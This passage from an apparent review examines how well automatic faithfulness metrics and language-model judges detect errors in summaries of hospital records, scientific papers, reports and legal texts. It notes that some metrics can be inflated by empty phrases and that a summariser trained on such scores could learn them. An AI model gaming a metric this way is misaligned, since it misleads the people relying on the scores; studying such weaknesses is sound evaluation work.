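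Dua and colleagues stress that the unsupported facts aren't necessarily wrong. A doctor may decide on a new dose at discharge or know something from talking to the patient. Their figure also covers whole discharge summaries, including plans for future care, so the hospital course alone might have a smaller share of unsupported facts. Still, a metric trained to treat every sentence by a doctor as faithful will accept statements that the notes don't support, while a strict metric would reject much of what doctors write.

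Adams and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training a new metric on machine-written summaries:

1. They chose clinical metrics that agreed well with the clinicians but depended relatively little on copying.
2. They generated summaries for the 2,700 HIV admissions and scored every sentence with these metrics.
3. They put the scores on a common scale and averaged them.
4. They trained a single model to predict the average from a summary sentence and its selected evidence.

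This "distilled" metric reached a correlation of 0.564, or 0.573 with coverage added. The best single metric with coverage reached 0.547. The difference between the two combinations with coverage was not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.081).

The result may also slightly overstate the new metric's performance, because the researchers apparently used the same clinicians' labels to choose the metrics in step 1 and to test the new one. Their best combination, an average of coverage, BARTScore and the distilled metric, reached 0.583. That score may also be slightly too high, because it was the best of 255 combinations on those 245 sentences.

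### Which errors the metrics detect

The metrics differed in the errors they detected best. The table leaves out the distilled metric:

| Error | Correlation with coverage | Best type of metric |
|---|---|---|
| Not in notes | 0.39 | CTC |
| Incorrect details | 0.25 | Entailment |
| Missing details | 0.02 | None did well |

CTC is trained to detect made-up words and entailment models to recognise contradictions, which fits their strengths. Missing details were the hardest errors to detect. Rarity can't be the main reason, because elements that were not in the notes were the easiest to detect and were almost as rare (about 30 in the 29 summaries, compared with about 27 missing details). An invented follow-up visit usually adds new words, but the sentence about the patient who walked independently may contain nothing that looks wrong.

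Newer models may make a different mix of errors. In *Faithful by Design*, entailment scores did worst on unsupported claims, such as a sentence that adds a drug's mechanism of action to a trial summary. Such a sentence may score high because it contradicts nothing in the trial record. Modern language models also reword more, so new words are a weaker sign of invention than they were for a model that copied 95 percent of its words.

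Inventions may be more common in newer summaries too. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers counted 10 inaccuracies and at least 33 inventions in summaries by a GPT model. Fifteen of the inventions filled in redacted parts of the notes, which would not happen with complete records. Even without those, inventions outnumbered inaccuracies, whereas at Columbia incorrect details were almost three times as common as elements not in the notes.

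Any method that checks only what a summary states will miss omissions. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) tested 52 summaries of mental health records, and a language-model judge gave all of them its top rating for faithfulness. The summaries left out about half of the medical concepts in the source, according to a separate measure. Summaries have to leave things out, so this is not necessarily a fault, but the faithfulness rating couldn't show whether any of the omissions were dangerous.

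### Why a copied sentence can be wrong

One of the machine's summaries copied the line "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note. The clinicians marked the line as incorrect because the patient was gravely ill by discharge. Another summary listed a patient as being on day 2 of 9 of pneumonia treatment, without the date needed to interpret this.

A news article usually describes events from a single point in time. A hospital record is a series of notes, each written on a particular day, and later notes can overrule earlier ones. Consider an invented record with three notes:

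> Monday: Continue warfarin 5 mg daily.
>
> Wednesday: Bleeding overnight. Warfarin held.
>
> Friday: Discharged home off anticoagulation.

If the summary copies "Continue warfarin 5 mg daily" from Monday's note, its coverage is 100 percent. A selection method based on word overlap picks that note, and an entailment model correctly finds that the note implies the sentence. BARTScore would also rate an exact copy highly. But a patient who followed the summary would take a drug that the doctors had stopped because of bleeding.

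Giving SummaC-ZS all three notes would not help, because the highest entailment score would still come from Monday's note. A metric needs to treat Wednesday's note as replacing Monday's, and to match "anticoagulation" on Friday to the same kind of treatment. Training on clinical text could help with the vocabulary, but the metric would still have to compare the dates.

Adams and colleagues warn of this danger. If a summary quotes an outdated lab result, selecting the note with that result would make the summary look correct. In his thesis, Adams proposes giving a language model the whole record and having it cite the most relevant evidence for its verdict. This differs from the study's practical advice to use as little source text as possible, but the two are compatible if most errors can be seen from one or two source sentences and a few require the patient's full history.

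Mistakes about time can be common even in summaries that otherwise seem faithful. The 52 summaries in *CliniCIRCA* contained only 5 distorted claims between them, but a separate check found 257 events placed incorrectly in time, or about 4 percent of all events.

### Do metrics built on news fail in medicine?

The study is good evidence that metrics built on news can work to some degree on medical text. The news-trained BARTScore had a correlation of 0.54 with clinicians' labels on hospital summaries, compared with 0.74 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.18 on XSum using the labels of Wang and colleagues. Those labels are of a different kind, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But clinical vocabulary can't have stopped the metric from working, at least for a summariser that reused the notes' own words.

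At 0.54, the correlation is still too low for a metric to replace a clinician's check. The scores account for about 29 percent of the variation in error rates between sentences. The correlation also does not show how many critical errors a given threshold would catch, because the labels counted minor and critical errors equally. The paper's abstract describes the metrics as correlating well with clinicians, but its introduction describes them as correlating poorly.

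The sample was also small. If the 245 sentences were independent, the 95 percent interval for BARTScore's correlation of 0.54 would run from 0.44 to 0.62. But sentences from the same summary share a patient and a set of notes. If each summary provided only as much information as one sentence, the interval would be 0.22 to 0.76. Adams and colleagues also reported each metric's result using the selection method that worked best on these same sentences, which makes the highest correlations look a little better than they would on new records.

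All the summaries came from one hospital and one model that predates ChatGPT. Adams and colleagues expect clinical training to matter more for large language models, which copy less from the source. A hospital that uses such a model may learn more from the quarter of sentences with the least copying than from the full test set. On those sentences, the news-trained BARTScore reached only 0.30.

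## Human labels on long documents

Hospital records differ from news in length, vocabulary and layout, so a study of them can't show how much length alone matters. Scientific papers and government reports are also long, but are written in full, edited sentences. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, ran what they believed was the first test of factuality metrics on summaries of such documents.

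They trained 24 versions of BART and PEGASUS, half on scientific papers from arXiv and half on reports by US government agencies (a collection called GovReport). Three annotators checked 204 summaries from each half, 4,190 sentences in all. A summary's label was the share of its sentences without an error. The annotators' agreement was 0.52, slightly below the 0.58 that FRANK's workers reached on news with the same error types. The models made errors in 35 percent of the arXiv summaries and 81 percent of the GovReport summaries, so a lack of errors can't explain low correlations here. The table gives Pearson correlations with the labels:

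| Metric | arXiv | GovReport |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on the same collection | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| BARTScore, not fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| SummaC | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| FactCC | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| FEQA | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| Entailment model on whole texts | −0.08 | −0.14 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FEQA and the whole-text entailment model. Koh and colleagues extended BARTScore's input limit to 8,000 tokens but gave the other two a shorter substitute for the source, apparently the sentences that best matched the reference summary. Those sentences may not include the evidence for the claims in the machine-generated summary.

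Training on similar text helped, unlike in the hospital study. Replacing FEQA's question-answering model with one based on SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, raised its correlation on arXiv from 0.06 to 0.22. BARTScore reached 0.51 on GovReport after fine-tuning on government reports, but only 0.19 after fine-tuning on arXiv papers. Fine-tuning on book summaries gave 0.36, so some of the gain may come from training on long inputs rather than on the same subject.

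Koh and colleagues also had people trace the sentences of about 800 reference summaries back to the source. A model limited to the first 1,000 tokens would miss about 80 percent of the information needed for the summaries, and one limited to 8,000 would still miss 20 percent. The second thousand tokens contained more of this information than the first, whereas news articles put their main facts at the top.

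### Scoring against retrieved passages

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, avoid truncation by searching the whole source for relevant passages. Their method works with any metric that compares two short texts:

1. A language model turns every sentence of the source and the summary into an embedding.
2. For each summary sentence, the program finds the $K$ source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
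3. It widens each of these by $w$ neighbouring sentences on either side, which gives $K$ snippets.
4. The metric scores the summary sentence against every snippet, and the program keeps the highest score.
5. The average over all summary sentences is the final score.

If $y_j$ is the $j$-th of $J$ summary sentences, $c_{jk}$ its $k$-th snippet and $m$ the metric, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\;\max_{1 \le k \le K}\; m(y_j \mid c_{jk})$$

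Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore as the metric, with $K = 3$ and $w = 1$.

Suppose that a summary of a long lease has two sentences, and that the metric returns scores between 0 and 1. The first sentence is "The tenant may end the lease on 30 days' notice." The search finds these source sentences:

| Source sentence | Similarity | Score of the widened snippet |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant may end this lease on 30 days' notice. | 0.96 | 0.95 |
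| The tenant may not end this lease during the first year. | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| The landlord may end this lease on 90 days' notice. | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The maximum is 0.95, so if the second summary sentence gets 0.85, the summary scores 0.90, even though a tenant who relied on it in the first year would be in breach of the lease. The search found the exception, but taking the maximum discarded it. Averaging the three snippet scores would lower the first sentence's score to 0.37, but it would also lower the scores of correct sentences, because most snippets neither support nor contradict the claim.

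To test the method, Bishop and colleagues created LongSciVerify, which contains 90 summaries by three systems of 15 PubMed and 15 arXiv papers. Three clinicians or advanced medical students labelled the PubMed summaries, and three people with degrees in physical science labelled the others. They judged three sentences per summary. Their agreement on sentences was 0.76 for PubMed and 0.54 for arXiv. The table gives Kendall's tau, computed over pairs of summaries, and includes results on LongEval, an earlier dataset with 40 PubMed summaries:

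| Metric | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| QuestEval | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| FactCC | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| ROUGE-2, compared with the source | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

LongDocFACTScore's advantage on its own dataset may owe a lot to how people labelled it. For each summary sentence, the labellers saw only two short passages from the paper, which the researchers had selected with the same kind of embedding search that the metric uses. If the search missed an exception elsewhere in the paper, the labellers would have missed it too. On LongEval, where labellers had the whole article, the metric barely beats ROUGE-2, which here only counts word pairs copied from the source. With 40 summaries, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.29 is roughly 0.08 to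 0.47.

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, later ran other metrics on both sets of PubMed labels. MiniCheck fell from 0.56 on LongSciVerify to 0.30 on LongEval, much like LongDocFACTScore. GPT-4o, prompted with the article, fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. One would expect this pattern if labels based on short passages favour metrics that use short passages, but the summarisers also differed between the two sets.

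The search made LongDocFACTScore over 15 times faster but added little accuracy. Across both halves of LongSciVerify, ordinary BARTScore reached 0.440, while LongDocFACTScore reached 0.610 with three snippets chosen by the search and 0.575 with a snippet for every source sentence. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring one summary sentence at a time against a short passage, which had also helped on hospital notes.

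### DiverSumm and scattered evidence

A three-sentence snippet is enough only if the evidence is in one place. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* examines this and introduces DiverSumm, a benchmark of 563 labelled summaries. DiverSumm combines the arXiv and GovReport labels from 2022 with labelled summaries of chemistry papers, meetings and groups of news articles.

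In four of the collections the paper analyses (CNN/Daily Mail, XSum, GovReport and the chemistry papers), between 18 and 48 percent of summary sentences combined several source sentences. Of these combinations, 64 percent in GovReport and 71 percent in the chemistry papers spanned at least 15 source sentences. These are estimates based on word overlap, but they suggest that taking the maximum score over short snippets will often miss part of the evidence.

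DiverSumm's labels are less vulnerable to averaging than *Averaging Bias* suggests. Annotators judged every sentence in the 293 arXiv and GovReport summaries, and each summary's label is based on those judgments. Only the other 270 summaries could have been labeled "faithful" for being mostly correct.

### Using the structure of the document

Zhong and Litman use rhetorical structure theory to try to keep related evidence together. The theory represents a text as a tree whose smallest units are phrases or clauses. Where two parts join, the tree marks which carries the main point and which supports it. Their method, StructScore, uses these trees in two ways.

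The first adjusts the score of each summary sentence according to its place in the summary's tree. In DiverSumm's sentence labels, errors were more common in sentences far from the main point and in complex ones. Only 10 percent of the sentences with a wrong name or other entity consisted of a single unit, compared with 23 percent of correct sentences. If $s_i$ is a sentence's original score, $x_i$ its closeness to the main point, $\bar{x}$ the average closeness in the summary and $h_i$ the height of the sentence's own part of the tree, then

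$$s_i^{*} = \left(s_i^{\,1 + (\bar{x} - x_i)}\right)^{1 + \alpha h_i}$$

Validation data led to $\alpha = 1$. Suppose two sentences both score 0.80 and the average closeness is 0.7. A simple, central sentence with $x = 0.9$ and $h = 0$ rises to 0.84, while a complex, peripheral one with $x = 0.5$ and $h = 2$ falls to 0.45. The second score drops because of a general expectation about where errors occur, not because the metric detected an error in that sentence. This could penalise a legal summary for including the exceptions to a rule.

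The second use is to split the source along its own tree instead of into chunks of fixed size. The standard chunks separated two consecutive sentences about methods in one government report, for example, while the tree kept them together. The table gives AUCs for MiniCheck, which here scores one summary sentence at a time:

| | MiniCheck | With adjusted scores | With tree-based splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
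| arXiv | 78.7 | 79.4 | 85.2 |
| GovReport | 83.2 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Chemistry papers | 59.7 | 60.1 | 63.6 |
| Meetings | 60.7 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Groups of news articles | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.8 |
| **DiverSumm average** | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |

Splitting along the tree clearly helped on papers and reports, but it hurt on groups of news articles, which have no common structure, and this cancelled most of the gain in the average. The results for arXiv and GovReport may be slightly too good, because Zhong and Litman looked for patterns of error in all 293 of these summaries and then tested on most of them.

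Two legal experts, each with a law degree and at least four years' professional experience, labelled 50 summaries of Canadian court decisions by comparing them with the decisions and with expert-written summaries. AlignScore had an AUC of 73.5, which rose to 76.6 with adjusted scores but fell to 59.4 with tree-based splitting. The same splitting raised MiniCheck's AUC from 61.1 to 69.0, and GPT-4o scored 67.7. The reported AUCs are consistent with 15 summaries having one label and 35 the other. With so few summaries, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the test can't show which method suits legal text.

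### Yes-or-no labels and shares of correct sentences

A 15-sentence summary gets the same yes-or-no label whether it has one error or 15. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, therefore compared such labels with continuous ones, which give the share of correct sentences or clauses. They ran 11 metrics and judges on four datasets: the arXiv and GovReport parts of DiverSumm, LongEval, the bills and medical papers from Ramprasad and colleagues, and 980 summaries of longer documents from *UniSumEval*.

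They conclude that continuous labels give a more reliable picture unless nearly all sentences have the same label. LongEval illustrates why, since the reported AUCs imply that only about five of its 80 summaries are free of errors. The AUC therefore depends almost entirely on how a metric scores those five. InFusE had the highest AUC (96.5) but the lowest correlation with the share of correct clauses (0.72). The larger MiniCheck model had the highest correlation (0.94) and an AUC of 90.1. On DiverSumm and UniSumEval, by contrast, the AUC and Pearson's correlation ranked the 11 systems almost identically.

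The balanced accuracies in the study understate how well the systems performed. A system accepted a summary if its average sentence score was above 0.5, but the label was "faithful" only if every sentence was correct. A summary with 3 incorrect sentences out of 15 would score 0.8 and be accepted, even if the system had detected all three. This mismatch probably explains much of why GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 53.2 on DiverSumm despite an AUC of 82.5.

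Differences between collections can inflate a correlation even when the labels are continuous, as they do on news. MiniCheck's Pearson correlation on LongEval was 0.80 overall, but 0.52 for summaries of stories and 0.41 for summaries of PubMed papers.

### Summaries by proprietary models

*UniSumEval* includes summaries from three generations of models, which Zhong and Litman analysed separately. The last column covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1:

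| Pearson correlation | BART and T5 | Open language models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Better summarisers make fewer errors, which lowers correlations, but the judges also missed a larger share of the remaining errors. On average, GPT-4o, Gemini and the larger MiniCheck model caught 64 percent of the sentences with added information in summaries by BART and T5, but only 7 percent of those in summaries by the proprietary models. They accepted 97 percent of the correct sentences in the proprietary models' summaries, so they were evidently too lenient on them.

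Some of the missed errors are debatable. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a story explores themes such as isolation and adaptation. The labellers counted this as added information because the story never says so, but many readers would accept it as a fair interpretation.

False alarms were common too. Across *UniSumEval*, people marked 392 of 5,299 sentences as wrong, while AlignScore flagged 904 and two other systems flagged over 1,100 each. More than three quarters of the flags were on sentences that people had accepted. Labeling errors partly explain disagreements like these. Of the 200 DiverSumm sentences on which systems disagreed with the labels most often, 177 had the label "correct", but many of those were fragments or ungrammatical sentences that the annotators should have marked.

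### Length apart from subject matter

PubMed papers appear in three of the four datasets, which makes it possible to compare sources of different lengths on roughly the same subject. The table gives Pearson correlations from Zhong and Litman:

| PubMed summaries | Average source length (words) | AlignScore | MiniCheck | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramprasad and colleagues | 1,797 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
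| *UniSumEval* | 3,187 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| LongEval | 3,888 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All four did better on the longer papers. Length itself is very unlikely to have helped, so something else must have outweighed it, most likely the number of errors. Nearly every LongEval summary contains an error, while the doctors who worked for Ramprasad and colleagues found very few. A low correlation on a set of long documents is therefore weak evidence that length caused it.

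The reverse comparison keeps length and summarisers the same and changes the subject. The bills that Ramprasad and colleagues used average 1,681 words, about as many as their medical papers, but AlignScore's correlation was 0.50 on bills and 0.14 on papers. Again, the summaries of papers had fewer errors. QAFactEval's Spearman correlation with the same attorneys' labels on bills was only 0.27. Since AlignScore did better with those labels, disagreement between the attorneys probably wasn't the main reason for QAFactEval's poor result.

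The best sign that length harms some metrics comes from government reports. AlignScore's correlation with human labels was 0.44 on DiverSumm's reports, which average about 2,000 words, but 0.08 on *UniSumEval*'s, which average about 6,300. MiniCheck's fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.47 to 0.54. The two trained checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, split the source into chunks, which GPT-4o did not have to do. However, *UniSumEval*'s summaries also come from newer models, which could explain some of the difference. Mujahid and colleagues avoided this problem by making controlled changes to the same summaries.

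Even the longest of these sources are short compared with many real records. The average *UniSumEval* report is less than a quarter as long as those in *LLM-ReSum*.

### Finding evidence and comparing it

Checking a summary against a long document involves finding the evidence and then comparing it with the claim. By 2026, language models were good at the comparison. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges as part of a benchmark for answering questions about documents that average 51 pages, though it contains no summaries. The models answering the questions had to cite a page for each fact they used, and a judge then decided whether the cited statements supported the facts that people had recorded for that page.

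| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.908 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.907 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.913 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.915 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.954 | 0.88 |

The judges were given evidence that people had already found and written down, not the full 51 pages. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do with a whole hospital record. Qwen3.6-Plus did slightly worse, with a kappa of 0.83, when it judged several facts in one call, which matters for systems that check claims in batches to save money.

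The models had to find the evidence themselves to answer the questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.9 percent correctly. Accuracy tended to fall as the relevant pages lay further apart, but Feng and colleagues found no clear effect of whether the evidence came early or late in the document. A claim that depends on blood tests scattered through a record may therefore be harder to check than one that depends on a single entry on the last page. Misread tables and charts caused many of the wrong answers, so a text-only record might be easier to check.

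## Controlled edits to summaries

Comparisons between labelled collections can't fully separate the effects of length, subject and error rate, because the sources, summarisers and labellers usually change together. A controlled edit changes one thing at a time. Researchers alter a summary in a known way and check whether a metric's score changes as it should. They need few new human labels, since they know in advance which version is better.

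The table shows some possible edits to the corrected council summary:

| Edit | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | "by 20 percent" instead of "by 12 percent" | Fall |
| Harmless rewording | "reduces library funding" instead of "cuts library funding" | Stay the same |
| Empty addition | "The document discusses" at the end | Not rise |

A good metric has to lower a summary's score when an edit introduces an error and leave the score alone when the edit is harmless. Testing this takes both kinds of edit, because a metric could catch every planted error by marking down all edited summaries, or handle every harmless edit correctly by giving all summaries the same score.

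### Planted errors in *GO FIGURE*

Gabriel and colleagues published an early version of this test in *GO FIGURE*. They planted one, two or three errors in human-written summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, XSum articles and chat conversations, using 500 summaries from each collection. A metric passed if its average score fell as the number of errors rose. The table gives averages for XSum, where ROUGE-1 evidently compares the summary with the article itself:

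| Metric and type of error | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA, wrong names and other entities | 27.9 | 23.2 | 20.1 | 15.8 |
| FEQA, other errors | 27.9 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| ROUGE-1, other errors | 10.6 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

ROUGE-1 rose slightly as the summaries got worse. FEQA fell by 12 points for entity errors but by less than 2 for other errors, which fits the earlier finding that question-answering metrics seldom generate questions about verbs and prepositions. *GO FIGURE* nevertheless reports a correlation of −1.00 between FEQA's scores and the number of errors for both types. This correlation is based on only three average scores, and it would be close to −1 whenever they fell in even steps, however small.

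FEQA did much worse on real errors than on planted ones. Gabriel and colleagues also had people mark the errors in 250 XSum summaries and 250 conversation summaries written by T5 models. FEQA's correlation with the number of errors should have been strongly negative, but it was 0.04 on XSum and −0.03 on the conversations. The best result for any metric on either set was −0.17. Averaging over hundreds of summaries probably made the planted errors look easier to detect than they were, because it removes the variation between individual summaries. A metric that fails on planted errors is a poor choice, but one that passes may still miss the errors a summariser makes.

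### Errors in graded steps

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scores track the amount of error in a text, using answers to questions rather than summaries. A language model wrote five versions of the correct answer to each of 100 Google queries. The first was a paraphrase, and each of the next four changed more facts. In one example, an answer about US independence first moves the declaration from July 4 to August 5, then changes the year to 1781, and finally says the colonies left Spanish rule.

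The researchers compared judges that gave a rating from 1 to 5 with programs that split an answer into claims and checked each one. One of these programs was RAGAS, a widely used toolkit. A perfect method's scores would have a correlation of −1 with the level of damage.

| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Prometheus 2 (7B) | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.74 | −0.86 |
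| Claims checked by an entailment model | Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims checked by RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that checking claims works better than asking for a rating. The two Llama rows support this, since both use the same language model. But the test favours methods that count claims, because each level changes roughly another fifth of the important facts and the share of correct claims therefore falls in even steps. A judge asked for a rating might reasonably give the lowest score to both of the last two levels. For a discharge summary with one wrong dose, the first step matters most, and these correlations don't measure it separately.

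The study offers some evidence that a language model can plant errors about as well as a person. For 20 questions, two evaluators compared the machine's versions with an expert's without knowing which was which. Of the 80 comparisons that didn't involve error-free paraphrases, 82.5 percent had no clear winner. However, the evaluators' agreement was barely above chance, at 0.11. The researchers also name as a limitation that they included no harmless edits, which means a method that marks down any change of wording could also have done well.

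### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace tested both sides, first in 2024 and then in a revised version for NeurIPS 2025. They compared QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a language-model judge. The judge was GPT-4o-mini with the direct-assessment prompt that Wang, Liang and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT.

Before editing any summaries, they measured how far surface features alone can predict human labels. They trained a small neural network on features such as shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words, and the length of the source relative to the summary. Its training labels came mostly from news summaries by older systems, and the researchers then applied it to newer datasets. They sorted the test summaries by its predictions:

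- **Easy:** the network was right and confident.
- **Medium:** the network was unsure, whether right or wrong.
- **Hard:** the network was wrong and confident.

The council summary with "20 percent" would probably be a hard case. It shares nearly all its words with the source, so a network that uses only surface features would predict that it is faithful.

All six metrics had their highest AUC on the easy summaries and did worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply, while the trained checkers and the judge declined less on the medium cases. This suggests that all the metrics depend to some extent on the same surface features as the network.

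However, part of the drop could come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as a mistake, so wrong labels are more common in the hard group. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 labels are wrong and the network judges 80 percent of the summaries correctly. If we ignore its confidence, the network would disagree with 230 labels, of which 40 (17 percent) would be wrong. Among the 770 labels it agrees with, only 10 would be wrong. Even a perfect metric would then seem to do worse on the hard summaries.

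### Corrections compared with harmless rewording

Controlled edits depend less on such labels. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries from GenAudit, a collection of machine-written summaries whose errors people had corrected with as few changes as possible. GenAudit covers news, Reddit posts and clinical text, though their paper gives no separate results for clinical text. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in eight ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as simplifying sentences, replacing words with synonyms or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

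QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after the corrections, and the paper reports the same for SummaC-Conv. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negative, even when the meaning stayed the same. Only the GPT-4o-mini judge consistently gave higher scores after corrections, and harmless changes mostly did not affect its scores.

For every metric except QuestEval and the judge, adding an irrelevant source sentence to a faulty summary often raised the score as much as correcting the error, or more. The SummaC-ZS scores from the earlier council example show how this can happen. The faulty summary scored (0.05 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.48, and the corrected one 0.60. If someone leaves the error in place and adds "The council approved the budget on Tuesday," a copied sentence that might score 0.99, the result is

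$$\frac{0.05 + 0.90 + 0.99}{3} = 0.65$$

The summary with the wrong percentage now scores higher than the corrected one. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. If the score is meant to estimate the share of supported sentences, it should rise, because two of three sentences are now correct instead of one of two. Ramprasad and Wallace accept that the added sentence is consistent with the source, but they argue that it should not make a faulty summary score higher than a corrected one. Their view makes more sense for a doctor deciding whether to rely on a discharge summary, since a wrong dose would still be there.

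### Inflating scores with empty phrases

An added sentence can change a metric's score without containing any information. Ramprasad and Wallace collected the summaries that each metric scored highest and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that only asserts that the summary agrees with the document.

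SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck each scored these phrases alone over 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Adding one to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction. The gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries by small models and by much more capable ones, such as GPT-4. A developer could therefore move up a ranking of summarisers by adding one meaningless phrase. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores barely changed.

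The paper prints some examples, which the researchers chose for their large effects. The last column below adds the plain average of the sentence's score and the phrase's score:

| Metric | Original sentence | Phrase alone | Sentence with phrase | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
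| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Averaging fully explains the result for UniEval and MiniCheck. Both still give the unsupported sentence a low score, but the phrase raises the average. Using the lowest sentence score instead would prevent this. Scores from SummaC-Conv and AlignScore rose by more than averaging predicts, so the phrase may also have changed how those metrics scored the sentence next to it.

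Ramprasad and Wallace argue that such edits are a fair test, even if nobody writes summaries like this, because developers present these metrics as suitable for any pair of source and summary. The phrase also came from real summaries, so it may affect ordinary scores. The risk is greater if a developer trains a summariser to get high scores, because training could unintentionally favour empty phrases.

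### When the source contradicts what a judge has learned

A different weakness of language-model judges is that knowledge from training can influence their verdicts, even when the prompt asks only about the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on ConflictBank, which pairs claims from Wikipedia with false versions and with articles altered to support the false versions. An ideal judge would always prefer the summary that the article supports, whether or not it is true.

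| Source | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine article | True | False | 0.2% |
| Altered article | False | True | 3.1% |

The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries was also significantly smaller with altered articles. The paper concludes that GPT models "often default" to their own knowledge, which is too strong for a 3 percent error rate, although that rate counts only cases where the unsupported summary scored higher. A smaller gap could also put more summaries on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

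In medicine and law, the details that depart from the usual are often the most important. If a patient's organs are mirrored, for example, appendicitis causes pain in the lower left abdomen. A judge model might accept a summary that puts the pain in the lower right, where it usually occurs, because that matches the textbooks. It might also accept "30 days' notice" in a summary of a statute that requires 45, if 30 is the common rule, or overlook a recent amendment. The summariser may have learned from the same kind of text, and so may be prone to replace unusual details with usual ones. The two models' mistakes would then coincide, and 3 percent could be an underestimate for these cases.

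Judges may have improved since GPT-4o-mini. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to grade answers to questions against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one and told the models to grade by that. Half of the answers matched the reference and half did not, so a judge that rejected everything would be 50 percent accurate. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions:

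| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference | Original reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

(The two "original" columns differ because the wrong answers in each test were written to match that test's replacement references.)

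GPT-4o did no better than chance when given random wrong references, mostly because it rejected answers that matched them. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. These figures suggest that the problem is largely gone in some newer models in this setting, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a fundamental limitation of language-model judges.

The losses were smaller for facts that change quickly and for replacement answers naming little-known people, presumably because the models had weaker expectations about them. A judge probably has no expectation about a particular patient's potassium level on a given day, so the danger should be greatest where a record conflicts with general medical knowledge, as with the mirrored organs. Lee and colleagues caution that they did not test summaries.

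*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports a larger effect in a newer model, GPT-5.2. When the model was told to answer multiple-choice questions using only a given passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge than if the passage agreed with that knowledge. This shows that newer models can still fail to set their knowledge aside. It doesn't directly contradict GPT-5's good performance as a judge, because GPT-5.2 was answering questions rather than judging answers.

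Changing the instructions helped only partly. Lee and colleagues found that stricter wording reduced GPT-4o's loss on random science references from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage or asking for an explanation made models rely on the passage more, and that contradictions had little effect when the task was just to copy the relevant sentence. A judge might therefore do better if it first quoted its evidence and then compared the quotation with the claim, though neither study tried this on summaries.

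### Long stories, court judgments and research papers

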